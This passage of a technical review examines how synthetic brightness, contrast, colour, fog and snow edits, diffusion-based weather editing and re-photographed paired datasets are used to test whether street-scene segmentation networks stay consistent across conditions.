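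The paper describes scaling each of the three properties by ten evenly spaced factors from 0.5 to 1.4. Using every combination would give 1,000 versions of each of the 100 images, or 100,000 in total, but the paper's summary lists 3,300. According to the dataset's Hugging Face card (*IPL Cityscapes LuminanceContrasts*), each property changes in turn, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original value. Steps of 0.1 would give 11 values per property, or 33 versions of each image, for a total of 3,300. The count therefore fits changing one property at a time, although the paper also plots results for luminance and contrast changing together.

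All these factors are relative to the original image. A factor of 0.5 lowers the mean brightness of a bright street from 100 to 50, and that of a shaded street from 50 to 25. Finding the light level at which a network fails therefore requires the resulting means as well as the factors.

### Clipping, and the difference between pixel values and light

After the change, the image has to be converted back to RGB, which an ordinary file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software usually clips higher values to 255. If half the pixels in a grey image are 100 and half are 200, multiplying by 1.4 should give 140 and 280, but the 280 is clipped to 255. The mean then rises by a factor of 1.32 instead of 1.4, and the contrast, which should have stayed at 0.47, drops to 0.41.

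Clipping also destroys detail. Multiplied by 1.4, neighbouring pixels of 200 and 240 both become 255, and the edge between them disappears. If only one colour channel clips, the hue shifts. The same factor turns an orange of (250, 120, 40) into (255, 168, 56), which is yellower because red can't rise in proportion to green and blue. Darkening doesn't clip in this way, but rounding merges neighbouring levels, so a factor of 0.5 leaves about half of the 256 levels. The mean and contrast are easy to measure again on the finished file, and the measured values describe the test better than the requested ones.

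Stored pixel values also aren't proportional to light. The common sRGB standard assigns more of its 256 levels to dark tones, where small differences are easier to see. The careful approach is to compute an image in linear luminance and then convert it to sRGB grey values, as was done for the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Contrast-Luminance-Frequency-Masking dataset*, a set of test images for studying the visibility of contrast.

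Skipping that step makes the dimming stronger than the factor suggests, by an amount that varies with pixel brightness. Multiplying a stored value of 128 by 0.6 gives 77, which represents only 34% of the original light. Dimming the light itself to 60% would give a stored value of about 101. For a very dark pixel with a stored value of 20, the same multiplication leaves 53% of the light. A paper that reports "luminance × 0.6" should specify whether the factor applies to stored values or to the light itself.

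Multiplication also scales down the camera's noise, whereas a real camera at dusk produces relatively noisy dark areas. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) therefore adds noise to the linear values, with the most in the darkest pixels. An evaluator can then vary dimming and noise separately, which is not possible with a pair of real photographs.

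### Coloured light

Street lamps and sunsets change the colour of a scene as well as its brightness. The colour that a camera or an eye registers depends on the light, the surface and the sensor. For a sensor with three channels $k$,

$$c_k = \sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\, r(\lambda)\, s_k(\lambda)$$

where the sum runs over wavelengths $\lambda$, $E$ is the spectrum of the light, $r$ the share of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength, and $s_k$ the sensitivity of the channel. If we knew $r$ for every pixel, we could swap $E$ for another light and calculate the new colours.

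Hernández-Cámara and colleagues estimate $r$ by assuming that a white light with equal energy at all wavelengths lit the original scene. For each pixel, they search a database of Munsell colour samples with known reflectances for the sample whose colour under this light is closest to the pixel's. They then relight the whole image with lights that form a grid around white in a standard colour diagram, in 20 directions (the hues) and at 6 distances from the centre (the saturations). This produces 120 versions of each image and 12,000 images in all. They describe the images at very high saturations as almost impossible in real life.

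The paper acknowledges that its method simplifies the scene, treating it as a flat mosaic of matte surfaces that each scatter light equally in all directions. Because the method has no information about the scene's geometry, it can't reproduce effects such as the red light that a real red car reflects onto the road beside it.

Many different reflectances can also produce the same colour (metamerism), so the pixel's colour doesn't determine the right one. Suppose a channel is equally sensitive to two wavelengths. One surface reflects 50% at both, and another reflects 90% at the first and 10% at the second. In flat light of strength 1, the channel registers 1.0 for both surfaces. In a light with strengths 1.5 and 0.5, it registers 1.0 for the first surface and 1.4 for the second. An evaluator who assumed the second surface when the first was correct would make the relit value 40% too high,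 and couldn't detect the error from the original image.

The method assumes the same light everywhere, so it treats a shaded patch of road in a Cityscapes photograph as a darker material, and the shadow stays in the same place in every relit version. It also assigns the sky and headlamps a reflectance, as it does a wall, even though they emit or scatter light. This makes it a well-controlled test of whether a network's predictions are robust to a colour cast, but a colour cast is only part of how a street scene changes in the evening.

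### Fog

Fog weakens the light from an object on its way to the camera, and it scatters daylight into the camera's view, which lays a pale veil over the object. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made Foggy Cityscapes with the standard optical model of these two effects:

$$I = J\,t + L\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the pixel's value in clear air, $I$ is its value in fog, and $L$ is the airlight, the colour of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from $d$ metres away. The severity is the attenuation coefficient $\beta$, which sets the density of the fog.

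Consider a dark car with a pixel value of 40, at a distance of 50 metres, under an airlight of 200. With $\beta = 0.005$, $t$ is $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.78, and the pixel becomes $40 \times 0.78 + 200 \times 0.22$, about 75. With $\beta = 0.02$, $t$ is 0.37 and the pixel becomes about 141. The same car would look very different nearer to the camera or further off:

| $\beta$ | Value at 10 m | Value at 50 m | Value at 150 m |
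|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 75 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 103 | 164 |
| 0.02 | 69 | 141 | 192 |

At 150 metres in the densest of these fogs, the car is only 8 levels darker than the fog around it. The same value of $\beta$ therefore changes the bottom of the image only mildly but almost erases the scene towards the horizon, and an average over the image hides this difference.

A simple reduction of contrast doesn't have this effect, because it pulls every pixel towards the image's mean by the same factor. Fog pulls each pixel towards the airlight by a factor that depends on distance. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that adding fog to Cityscapes raised mean luminance as well as lowering both kinds of contrast. The earlier example shows why contrast drops so much. If the whole scene were at one distance with $t = 0.6$, the standard deviation would fall from 30 to 18, as in the last row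 of the table of operations, but the mean would rise from 100 to 140. Contrast would drop to 0.182, compared with 0.255 if only the standard deviation fell.

Meteorologists describe fog by visibility. In this model, visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05. Solving $e^{-\beta d} = 0.05$ gives

$$\text{visibility} = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.003 per metre. Sakaridis and colleagues made versions with $\beta$ of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, for visibilities of roughly 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres.

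Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use the Foggy Cityscapes versions with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, but print the coefficients as 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2. The last two are almost certainly misprints for 0.01 and 0.02. Coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 would mean visibilities of 30 and 15 metres, which the dataset doesn't include. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, a method for segmentation in bad weather, list 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for the same dataset. Regenerating the fog from the misprinted values would make the test far harsher.

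The equation describes light, so the point about stored values applies here too. The 141 above comes from putting stored values straight into the formula. Converting the same 40 and 200 to linear light first, then converting the result back to sRGB, gives a foggy pixel of about 164.

Distance is the hard part in practice, because Cityscapes has only estimates from a pair of cameras, and these have large holes and errors. To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues first discard the estimate wherever a pixel's colour differs too much between the two cameras. They then divide the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fit a flat plane in space to each patch that has enough good estimates. They give every other patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. They compute $t$ from the completed distances and smooth it with a filter that preserves the edges in the clear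 photograph.

Any remaining errors in distance put the wrong amount of fog on a pixel. If the edge of the dark car at 50 metres is assigned the distance of a wall at 100 metres, its value at $\beta = 0.02$ becomes 178 instead of 141, and the car gets a pale fringe. This is a problem for measuring invariance, because a label that changes at the fringe has responded to a mistake in the simulation. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) attributes visible artefacts in Foggy Cityscapes to inaccurate depth, and avoids them by adding fog to computer-generated street scenes, where the distance of every pixel is known exactly.

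*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) keeps the real photographs and improves the distance estimates instead. Its version, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, uses the borders between labelled objects to stop the fog from spreading across them, which generally makes the edges cleaner. But the fog then depends partly on the true labels, so a network could in principle detect a border from the fog itself.

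The model also assumes that the airlight is the same across the whole image, which is generally true only by day, and that the fog is equally dense everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues noticed that fog looks unconvincing when added to sunny photographs, which have hard shadows. For a refined set, they kept only overcast scenes in which the pixel chosen to represent the airlight was sky. Of the 3,475 finely labelled images, 550 passed, including 52 of the 500 validation images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested on 1,500 foggy images, three versions of each of 500 scenes, so they can't have used only the refined set.

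### Brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow in five levels

Many researchers use a ready-made collection of image changes. The best known comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which defines 15 kinds of "corruption", each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying them to the photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying whole images. Brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow represent changes in lighting or weather, and the other corruptions include blur, noise and compression. Kamann and Rother applied most of the collection to Cityscapes, although they found its realism "rather lacking".

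The code shows what the levels mean. These are the main settings for images more than 64 pixels wide, from the adapted copy in YAMLE, a machine-learning software package:

| Change | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Amount added, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Factor on each value's distance from the mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
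| Fog | Strength of the fog layer | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Frost | Weight of the image | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Frost | Weight of a photograph of ice | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Snow | Weight of the image against a whitened copy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The brightness change only brightens images, so it can't simulate dusk. It adds the same amount to every pixel, which lowers contrast. For the earlier grey image with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, level 3 raises the mean to about 177 and cuts the contrast from 0.424 to 0.240. Any pixel originally above about 178 reaches the upper limit.

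Level 3 of the contrast change leaves the mean of the same image at 100 and cuts the contrast to 0.085. Level 1, the mildest, multiplies contrast by 0.4, which reduces it more than the lowest factor in Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' range, 0.5. A network could therefore perform well throughout their contrast test and still perform poorly at level 1 here.

The fog involves no distances. The code generates a random cloud pattern with values $p$ between 0 and 1, adds it to the image with strength $c$ and rescales the result. For an image whose brightest value is 1, each pixel becomes

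$$\frac{J + c\,p}{1 + c} = J\,t + p\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

This has the same form as the optical model, but with patchy airlight and a single transmission for the entire image. The transmission is 0.40 at level 1 and 0.25 at level 5. In Foggy Cityscapes, when visibility is 150 metres, an object 46 metres away has a transmission of 0.40. Level 1 therefore gives the road just ahead of the car and a tower on the horizon the same transmission, as if both were 46 metres away in dense fog. Levels 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in the texture of the cloud.

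For snow, the code scatters random specks, blurs them along a slanting direction and adds them to a partly whitened image. Seven settings control the result, and not all of them rise or fall steadily with severity. For example, the factor that enlarges the specks is 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5 at the five severity levels. Frost lays a photograph of ice crystals over the scene. Snow, frost and fog all use random numbers, so an evaluator comparing two networks should save the modified images or fix the random seed.

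Level 3 of one change and level 3 of another are therefore not measured in the same unit. Even for one type of change, the strength of a given level depends on the size of the image. YAMLE multiplies contrast by 0.4 at level 3 for images up to 32 pixels wide, but at level 1 for larger images. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the code, expects images of 224 × 224 pixels. Cityscapes images are more than 2,000 pixels wide, so snow specks with a fixed size in pixels would cover a much smaller part of any car.

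### Comparing severities across types of change

Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the types differ in difficulty, and give the example that fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does. They correct for this by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at level $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{network}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

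Kamann and Rother adapt the formula to segmentation by replacing the error rate with 1 − mIoU and AlexNet with a reference segmentation network. They include only the first three levels for noise, so their noise and fog averages cover different ranges.

The choice of baseline doesn't affect how networks rank on one type of change, since every network's errors are divided by the same number. But it can affect which change a network appears to handle worst, although Hendrycks and Dietterich say any baseline will do. Suppose a network averages 30% errors under the brightness change and 60% in fog. If the baseline's errors are 45% and 80%, the network's scores are 0.67 and 0.75, and fog looks worse. If another baseline's errors are 40% and 85%, the scores are 0.75 and 0.71, and brightness looks worse.

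ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, uses many very small steps instead of five large ones. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the brightness changes gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often a classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next. This detects flickering well but can miss a lasting change. If a classifier switches from "car" to "truck" halfway through 31 frames and doesn't switch back, its prediction changes in only 1 of 30 steps, even though it is wrong either before or after the switch. Also comparing each frame with the original image would show that about half the predictions no longer match.

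Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, define lighter and darker versions of a colour channel so that they can't clip. For a channel value $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$v_{\text{lighter}} = \alpha\, v_{\max} + (1-\alpha)\,v \qquad\qquad v_{\text{darker}} = \alpha\, v_{\min} + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

With the usual limits of 0 and 255, the result stays within range. Darkening with $\alpha = 0.4$ multiplies pixel values by 0.6. Lightening mixes in white, as fog of uniform transmission does, and so reduces contrast.

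An $\alpha$ of 0.4 still changes an image by a different amount in the red channel than in the brightness channel. Zheng and colleagues therefore pass the original and modified images through a neural network and measure the distance between the two sets of internal features, using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). They define sensitivity as the change in mIoU per unit of KID. In principle, this puts a red tint and a blur on the same scale.

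The choice of network for the features matters a lot. In their text, Zheng and colleagues mention a separate Inception network, a standard image classifier, but under their formula they define the features as coming from the segmentation network itself. The measured size of an environmental change would then depend on the network being tested. If its features hardly react to fog, the measured change would be small, and a slight drop in its mIoU could look like high sensitivity. A fixed, separate network avoids this problem, though its distances would still depend on which image differences it detects.

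## Can simulated, edited or re-photographed scenes stand in for real weather?

The changes described so far recompute the pixel values of an existing photograph, but they leave out other effects of real conditions, such as wet roads reflecting headlamps or street lamps coming on at night. To include these effects, researchers can render a street in a simulator, use an image generator to repaint a photograph, or photograph the same street again in bad weather. These methods hold different things constant between the two images, so they also differ in which pixels can be used to compare predictions.

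### Simulators

A driving simulator such as CARLA can render a street from a 3D model of a town in clear weather, pause, add fog and render the street again from the same position. The two images are an aligned pair in the strict sense, with every car and pedestrian in the same place. The simulator also provides the class of the surface behind each pixel, and pixel agreement can be measured over the whole image.

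Not every simulated image belongs to such a pair. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIFT as a dataset of simulated city streets with both continuous and discrete changes of scene. Suppose fog thickens over ten seconds while a simulated car drives at 50 km/h. The car covers about 140 metres in that time, so the first and last frames show different parts of the street. Comparing them pixel by pixel would be meaningless, even though both have perfect labels.

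Rendered streets also look different from photographs, whatever the weather. If a network trained on photographs mislabels a rendered pavement on a clear day, its stability in rendered fog is weak evidence that it would be stable in real fog, so it is worth checking its accuracy on the simulator's clear images first.

### Repainting a photograph

Yin and colleagues prefer to edit real photographs. Their method, Gen4Seg, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description.

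A vision-language model first describes the photograph in words. A language model then rewrites only the part of the description about the attribute to be changed, such as the weather. Next, DDIM inversion runs the diffusion model backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. The model generates two images in parallel from this noise, one with the old description and one with the new. For part of the process, it copies internal features and attention maps from the first image into the second, which preserves the layout. An add-on network called ControlNet also uses the true label map to steer the edit towards the original outlines. If this works, the original labels remain correct for the edited image.

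Giving the editor the true labels makes the edited weather depend partly on the answer the network is supposed to find, a problem shared by simulated fog that follows the borders of labelled objects. ControlNet may, for example, keep the outline of a distant car sharper than real snowfall would.

### Separating the editor's effect from the weather's

A diffusion model changes an image a little even if the description stays the same. Yin and colleagues measure this effect with a null edit: they add noise to each photograph and remove it again using the unedited description. They tested 13 segmentation networks on edited versions of two standard datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff. These are the average mIoU scores:

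| Images | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Null edit | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| Weather edit | 79.64 | 37.47 |

Yin and colleagues call the effect of the diffusion process negligible compared with that of the edited attributes. This is fair for COCO, where the null edit accounts for 0.69 of the 7.11 points lost, or about a tenth. But for weather edits on Pascal, it accounts for 1.24 of the 4.79 points lost, or about a quarter. One network, X-Decoder, falls from 89.84 to 87.21 under the null edit and also scores 87.21 under the weather edit. Unless one of those figures is a copying error, the editor, not the weather, caused its whole loss. Yin and colleagues sensibly use the null edit rather than the original photographs as the baseline for their retention ratios.

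Subtracting the null edit probably doesn't remove all of the editor's incidental damage, because turning a lawn white requires far more repainting than reproducing it. The sets of images may also differ. Yin and colleagues describe the null edit as a reconstruction of the validation set, but they made the edited sets from selected images with a prominent object covering more than 20% of the frame, then filtered the results by hand. If they didn't make the same selection for the null edit, part of the gap between the two scores comes from the choice of images.

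The null edit is even more important for measuring agreement, where subtraction fails altogether. Suppose that 4% of pixels change their label between the original and the null edit, and 10% between the original and the weather edit. It's tempting to attribute the remaining 6% to the weather. But the two sets of pixels may not overlap, in which case the labels on the null edit and the weather edit differ on up to 14% of pixels. In general, if the first share is $a$ and the second is $b$, the share $d$ of pixels that differ between the null edit and the weather edit satisfies

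$$|b - a| \le d \le a + b$$

It is better to compute $d$ directly, by comparing the predictions on the null edit with those on the weather edit. The published results are mIoU scores against the true labels, so $d$ can't be calculated from them.

### How realistic are the edits?

To check realism, Yin and colleagues edited Cityscapes images to show snow, rain, fog and night, then compared them with real street photographs of the same four conditions from *ACDC*, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021). They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which, like the KID described earlier, compares the features of two sets of images. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike.

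| Condition | Gen4Seg | Best other method | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 150.61 | 164.59 (GenVal) | – |
| Rain | 143.47 | 172.04 (GenVal) | 242.28 |
| Fog | 137.15 | 155.09 (GenVal) | 272.58 |
| Night | 186.69 | 154.30 (Multi-weather) | 274.45 |

GenVal is an earlier diffusion method that generates a new image from a label map and a text prompt, and Multi-weather uses older style-transfer networks. Gen4Seg scores best in three conditions but ranks third at night, behind Multi-weather and narrowly behind GenVal (181.57). Yin and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are bad at manipulating brightness and light.

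The FID scores need some care. Yin and colleagues write that they computed FID against ACDC's images in normal conditions, yet they list ACDC's own snow, rain, fog and night images with an FID of exactly 0. Photographs of snow can't have zero distance from photographs taken in clear weather, so either the reference was different for each condition or the zeros are only a convention. If the reference was clear weather, an editor could get a good score by barely changing the weather. A second score partly guards against this by measuring the share of edited images that CLIP, a network that compares images with text, judges to match the new description better than the old one. For Gen4Seg, this share ranges from 96.5% at night to 100% in snow.

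FID also mixes weather with everything else that differs between two sets, including the city and the camera. SHIFT scores poorly partly because its streets are computer graphics. And since FID compares whole sets of images, it can't show whether an edit preserved a particular car.

### A filter that may remove the hard pixels

Gen4Seg has a filter for parts of an image where the edit went wrong. After discarding images that match their descriptions badly, it uses a segmentation network trained on real images, UperNet, to look for suspicious pixels. If UperNet gives the true class a probability $p$ at some pixel, its loss there is $-\ln p$. Let $l_g$ be the average loss for class $g$ on real images. The filter drops a pixel of class $g$ from the evaluation if its loss on the edited image is

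$$\text{above } 2\,l_g \quad \text{or} \quad \text{below } \tfrac{1}{2}\,l_g$$

If the average loss for "car" is 0.1, this rule keeps a car pixel only if its loss is between 0.05 and 0.2, which means UperNet must give "car" a probability between 82% and 95%. When UperNet labels a pixel wrongly, it gives the true class a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least 0.69. The rule therefore removes every pixel that UperNet gets wrong in any class with an average loss below about 0.35.

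This is a serious problem for a robustness test. A high loss can mean either that the edit failed or that the car is hard to recognise in the snow, and the test should count the second case. Yin and colleagues set the factor at 2 to avoid excessive filtering, but the calculation suggests that 2 is still very strict. They report that the filtered regions include object boundaries as well as failed edits, and boundaries are hard to label in ordinary photographs too.

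The filter also drops the easiest pixels. When the average loss is 0.1, it removes any pixel on which UperNet is more than 95% sure of the right answer. The filter could therefore raise or lower the tested networks' scores, and the effect will differ between networks that resemble UperNet and those that don't. Reporting scores with and without the filter would show how large the effect is. When measuring agreement, the evaluator should also use the same surviving pixels for the null edit and the weather edit.

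Yin and colleagues also manually removed images of people and animals facing the camera, because the diffusion model sometimes distorts faces. The results are therefore based on fewer images of people, a class that matters a great deal on the road.

### Editing by instruction, with people as the filter

*Cityscape-Adverse* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method, editing Cityscapes photographs with CosXLEdit, a diffusion model trained to follow editing instructions. The model received requests such as "change the weather to rainy", but no label map. It produced eight versions of each image: rainy, foggy, spring, autumn, snow, sunny, night and dawn.

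People then checked the edited versions of the 500 validation images and rejected those in which the scene had changed. They accepted all the sunny, night and dawn images, and between 93.2% (autumn) and 99.0% (rainy) of the images for each other condition. Among the rejected images was a foggy street where parts of a person disappeared into the mist while other parts stayed clear. A spring edit replaced the road with a flower garden, and some autumn edits put trees on roofs or in the sky. A network that correctly changed its labels in these places would lose points.

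Human judgement avoids the circularity of using one segmentation network to select the test pixels for others, but it is less precise. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that their single round of checking was subjective and may have missed some errors. They accepted images in which people had turned orange, because the people were still recognisable. A checker can easily see that a road has become a garden, but is unlikely to notice that a distant kerb has moved by three pixels, and such small shifts affect pixel agreement.

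Suryanto and colleagues compare the edited images directly with the original photographs, without a null edit. Averaged over six networks, mIoU dropped by 23.2 points on the "sunny" images, 17.1 at night and 9.8 in fog. Hard shadows and glare can confuse a network, but it would be surprising if sunshine were more than twice as harmful as fog. A more likely explanation is that the editor changed more than the light, for example by making colours unnaturally strong. A null edit would help to test this.

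### Photographing the same place again

Re-photographing a scene in different conditions avoids image editing but requires returning to the same spot. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove around Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove the same routes in clear daylight. They matched the recordings by GPS, so each of the 4,006 annotated images taken in bad conditions has a clear-daylight counterpart from approximately the same viewpoint. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average, partly because annotators consulted the counterpart to label regions that were unreadable in the original.

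Pixels are hard to compare when a scene is re-photographed from only approximately the same position. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is half a metre further to the left on the second drive. A lamp post 10 metres away then moves by 50 pixels in the image, and a building 50 metres away moves by 10. Shifting the whole image can't correct both, so the evaluator has to estimate the distance to the surface shown at each pixel and recompute the view. Even then, some surfaces are visible in only one of the images.

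The two drives also took place at different times and in different traffic, so some of the correct labels differ. The evaluator can compare only roads, buildings and similar surfaces, but this leaves out cars, people and other movable objects, which are among the most important classes for driving.

A less obvious difference is that the camera was mounted in front of the windscreen at night and in normal conditions, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A comparison between clear weather and rain therefore includes the effect of the windscreen, while one between day and night does not.

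ACDC is therefore much better for measuring accuracy than for measuring whether predictions agree across conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues intended the paired clear-weather images to help with annotation and training, not for testing invariance.

Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherProof*, criticise ACDC's pairs for large differences in content and structure. They took their own pairs from GT-RAIN and WeatherStream, two existing collections of clear and degraded images of nearly identical scenes. The dataset has about 174,000 images, and both images in a pair share one label map, so pixel agreement can be measured over nearly the whole image, apart from what the dataset marks as background.

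WeatherProof's image pairs match closely, but they are limited in what they can test. The dataset has ten classes, including tree, road, building and three kinds of terrain, but none for cars or people. One terrain class is snow, and because both images in a pair share the same labels, any snow on the ground must appear in both. The pairs can therefore test the effect of falling snow but not of newly settled snow. The dataset also doesn't measure how severe the weather is, and a single image may combine rain with fog.

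Gella and colleagues argue that any performance gap between the two images in a pair must come from the weather. This is nearly right if the light and camera settings also stayed the same. An average score can hide opposite changes in individual classes. InternImage, a network trained on bad-weather images, scored 52.96% mIoU on the clear images and 43.32% on the degraded ones. Its IoU for sky fell from 77.17% to 36.45%, but its IoU for "structure" rose from 30.18% to 41.01%. Bad weather is unlikely to make structures easier to see in general, so the rise probably reflects the training on bad weather.

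Gella and colleagues also trained networks with a loss term that penalises different outputs for the two images in a pair. This term measures disagreement between predictions on real weather. But they report their results only as IoU with the true labels, so it is unknown how closely the networks' predictions agreed within each pair.

WeatherProof was the basis of a 2026 challenge on segmentation in bad weather. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* reports that mIoU rose from 0.69 to 0.79 when training included unlabelled bad-weather images as well as labelled clear ones. The method's consistency term compares altered copies of the same bad-weather image with each other, never with the clear partner, so even this method makes no direct use of the pairing.

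In paired data, a good pair holds the scene constant between its two images, but the average over all pairs still depends on which scenes the dataset contains. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that one large network lost 16.1 points of mIoU between the validation and test images. Their own system lost 6.5 points and reached 59.9% mIoU on the test images.

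### Matching points instead of pixels

When images from two drives don't line up, an evaluator can ignore most of the pixels and compare only points that certainly match. The evaluator reconstructs 3D points from a summer drive and a winter drive, aligns the two reconstructions, and pairs the points that occupy the same position. Each pair links a pixel in a summer image to a pixel in a winter image. Agreement is the share of pairs in which the network gives both pixels the same label.

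These links account for camera movement, so they suit comparisons across seasons. They cover only a small part of the image, mostly fixed surfaces with enough texture to reconstruct, such as façades and road markings. Sky has no 3D points, and a pedestrian won't be in the same place six months later. If software matches points by appearance, points that snow has altered drop out, and the score will be too high. Matching by position avoids this, but the evaluator then has to check that nothing, such as a parked van, blocks the point in either image.

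A lidar can provide a rough check on the network's predictions without hand-made labels. It measures distances with its own laser light, so it can work in the dark and distinguish flat ground from an obstacle. If the network labels a pixel "road" and the lidar detects a vertical surface there, the label is probably wrong. Repeating the drive in several seasons would show when such conflicts become common. This tests accuracy rather than agreement between predictions, but only coarsely, since flat ground could be road, pavement or grass. Heavy rain and fog also disturb the laser.

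### Do artificial changes predict results in real weather?

Suryanto and colleagues took six network architectures trained on the original Cityscapes images and tested them on both their edited images and ACDC. The averages below come from their published scores.

| Condition | Edited Cityscapes (mIoU) | Real photographs in ACDC (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or original | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Rain | 66.3 | 52.8 |
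| Fog | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| Snow | 41.8 | 49.1 |
| Night | 61.7 | 22.6 |

The streets differ between the two columns, so the absolute numbers aren't directly comparable. Routes also differ within the second column, where the networks did better in fog than in clear weather, presumably because the foggy routes were easier. Even so, scores drop 38 points at night in real photographs but only 17 in edited ones. Snow is by far the hardest condition in the edited images, while night is the hardest in the real photographs. The edited night scenes are probably too easy, perhaps because the editor darkens the street but leaves everything in it visible. An evaluator who relied on them would greatly overestimate how well the networks perform at night.

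The edited images do much better at ranking the networks. From worst to best, the order on edited night images is DeepLabV3+, DDRNet, ICNet, SegFormer, Mask2Former and SETR. The order on real night images is the same, except that DeepLabV3+ and DDRNet swap places, as do ICNet and SegFormer. Six networks are too few to prove much, but edited images can apparently rank networks fairly well even when they poorly predict how badly the networks fail.

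Training results give further evidence that the edits reproduce some features of real conditions. When Suryanto and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on edited images instead of the originals, their average mIoU on real night images rose from 15.8% to 34.6%. For three transformers, a newer type of network, the average rose from 29.3% to 40.4%. For rain, the convolutional average rose by only 0.8 points and the transformer average fell by 1.0. However, edited images can be useful for training without being an accurate test, because darkened images that are too easy may still teach a network to rely less on brightness.

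Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied the ranking question on a larger scale, using the ready-made image corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) for Cityscapes, from the U-Net of 2015 to InternImage of 2023. They scored networks trained on Cityscapes on ACDC and on all 15 corruptions at severity level 3. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores, which is 1 if one score rises in a straight line with the other and 0 if there is no linear relation.

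| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, but not for every condition. Their correlations are too weak to support their suggestion that the result removes the need to photograph real bad weather. The average score on the corruptions has a correlation of 0.759 with ACDC scores, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in them. For fog, the figure is only 12%.

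The weak results for night and fog are unsurprising, since the brightness corruption only makes images brighter and the artificial fog ignores distance. Frost, made by pasting a photograph of ice crystals over a street scene, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The difference may be partly luck. With 26 independent networks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for a correlation of 0.349, and from about 0.40 to 0.85 for 0.680. Even if the difference is real, an artificial change can correlate with real weather without resembling it, because better networks tend to do better on everything. The same could be true of snow, since Agnihotri and colleagues admit that artificial snow looks different from real snow to a human observer.

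One baseline is the correlation between accuracy on unmodified Cityscapes images and accuracy on ACDC. If this were also around 0.76, testing on corrupted images would add little to what the ordinary benchmark already predicts. All these scores compare predictions with true labels, so they don't show whether a network whose predictions stay the same under artificial fog also keeps them the same in real fog.

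### Choosing a source of pairs

The choice depends on what one wants to measure.

| Source | Pixels usable for agreement | Suited to | Not suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one moment rendered twice | All | Finding the severity at which labels change | Predicting how a network behaves on photographs |
| Gen4Seg | All that survive the filter, with the null edit as baseline | Changing the weather in any photograph | Night scenes, or failures that the filter removes |
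| Cityscape-Adverse | All, in images that people accepted | Ranking networks on familiar streets | Separating weather from the editor's side effects |
| ACDC | Fixed surfaces, after correcting the viewpoint | Accuracy in severe real conditions | Agreement on cars and people |
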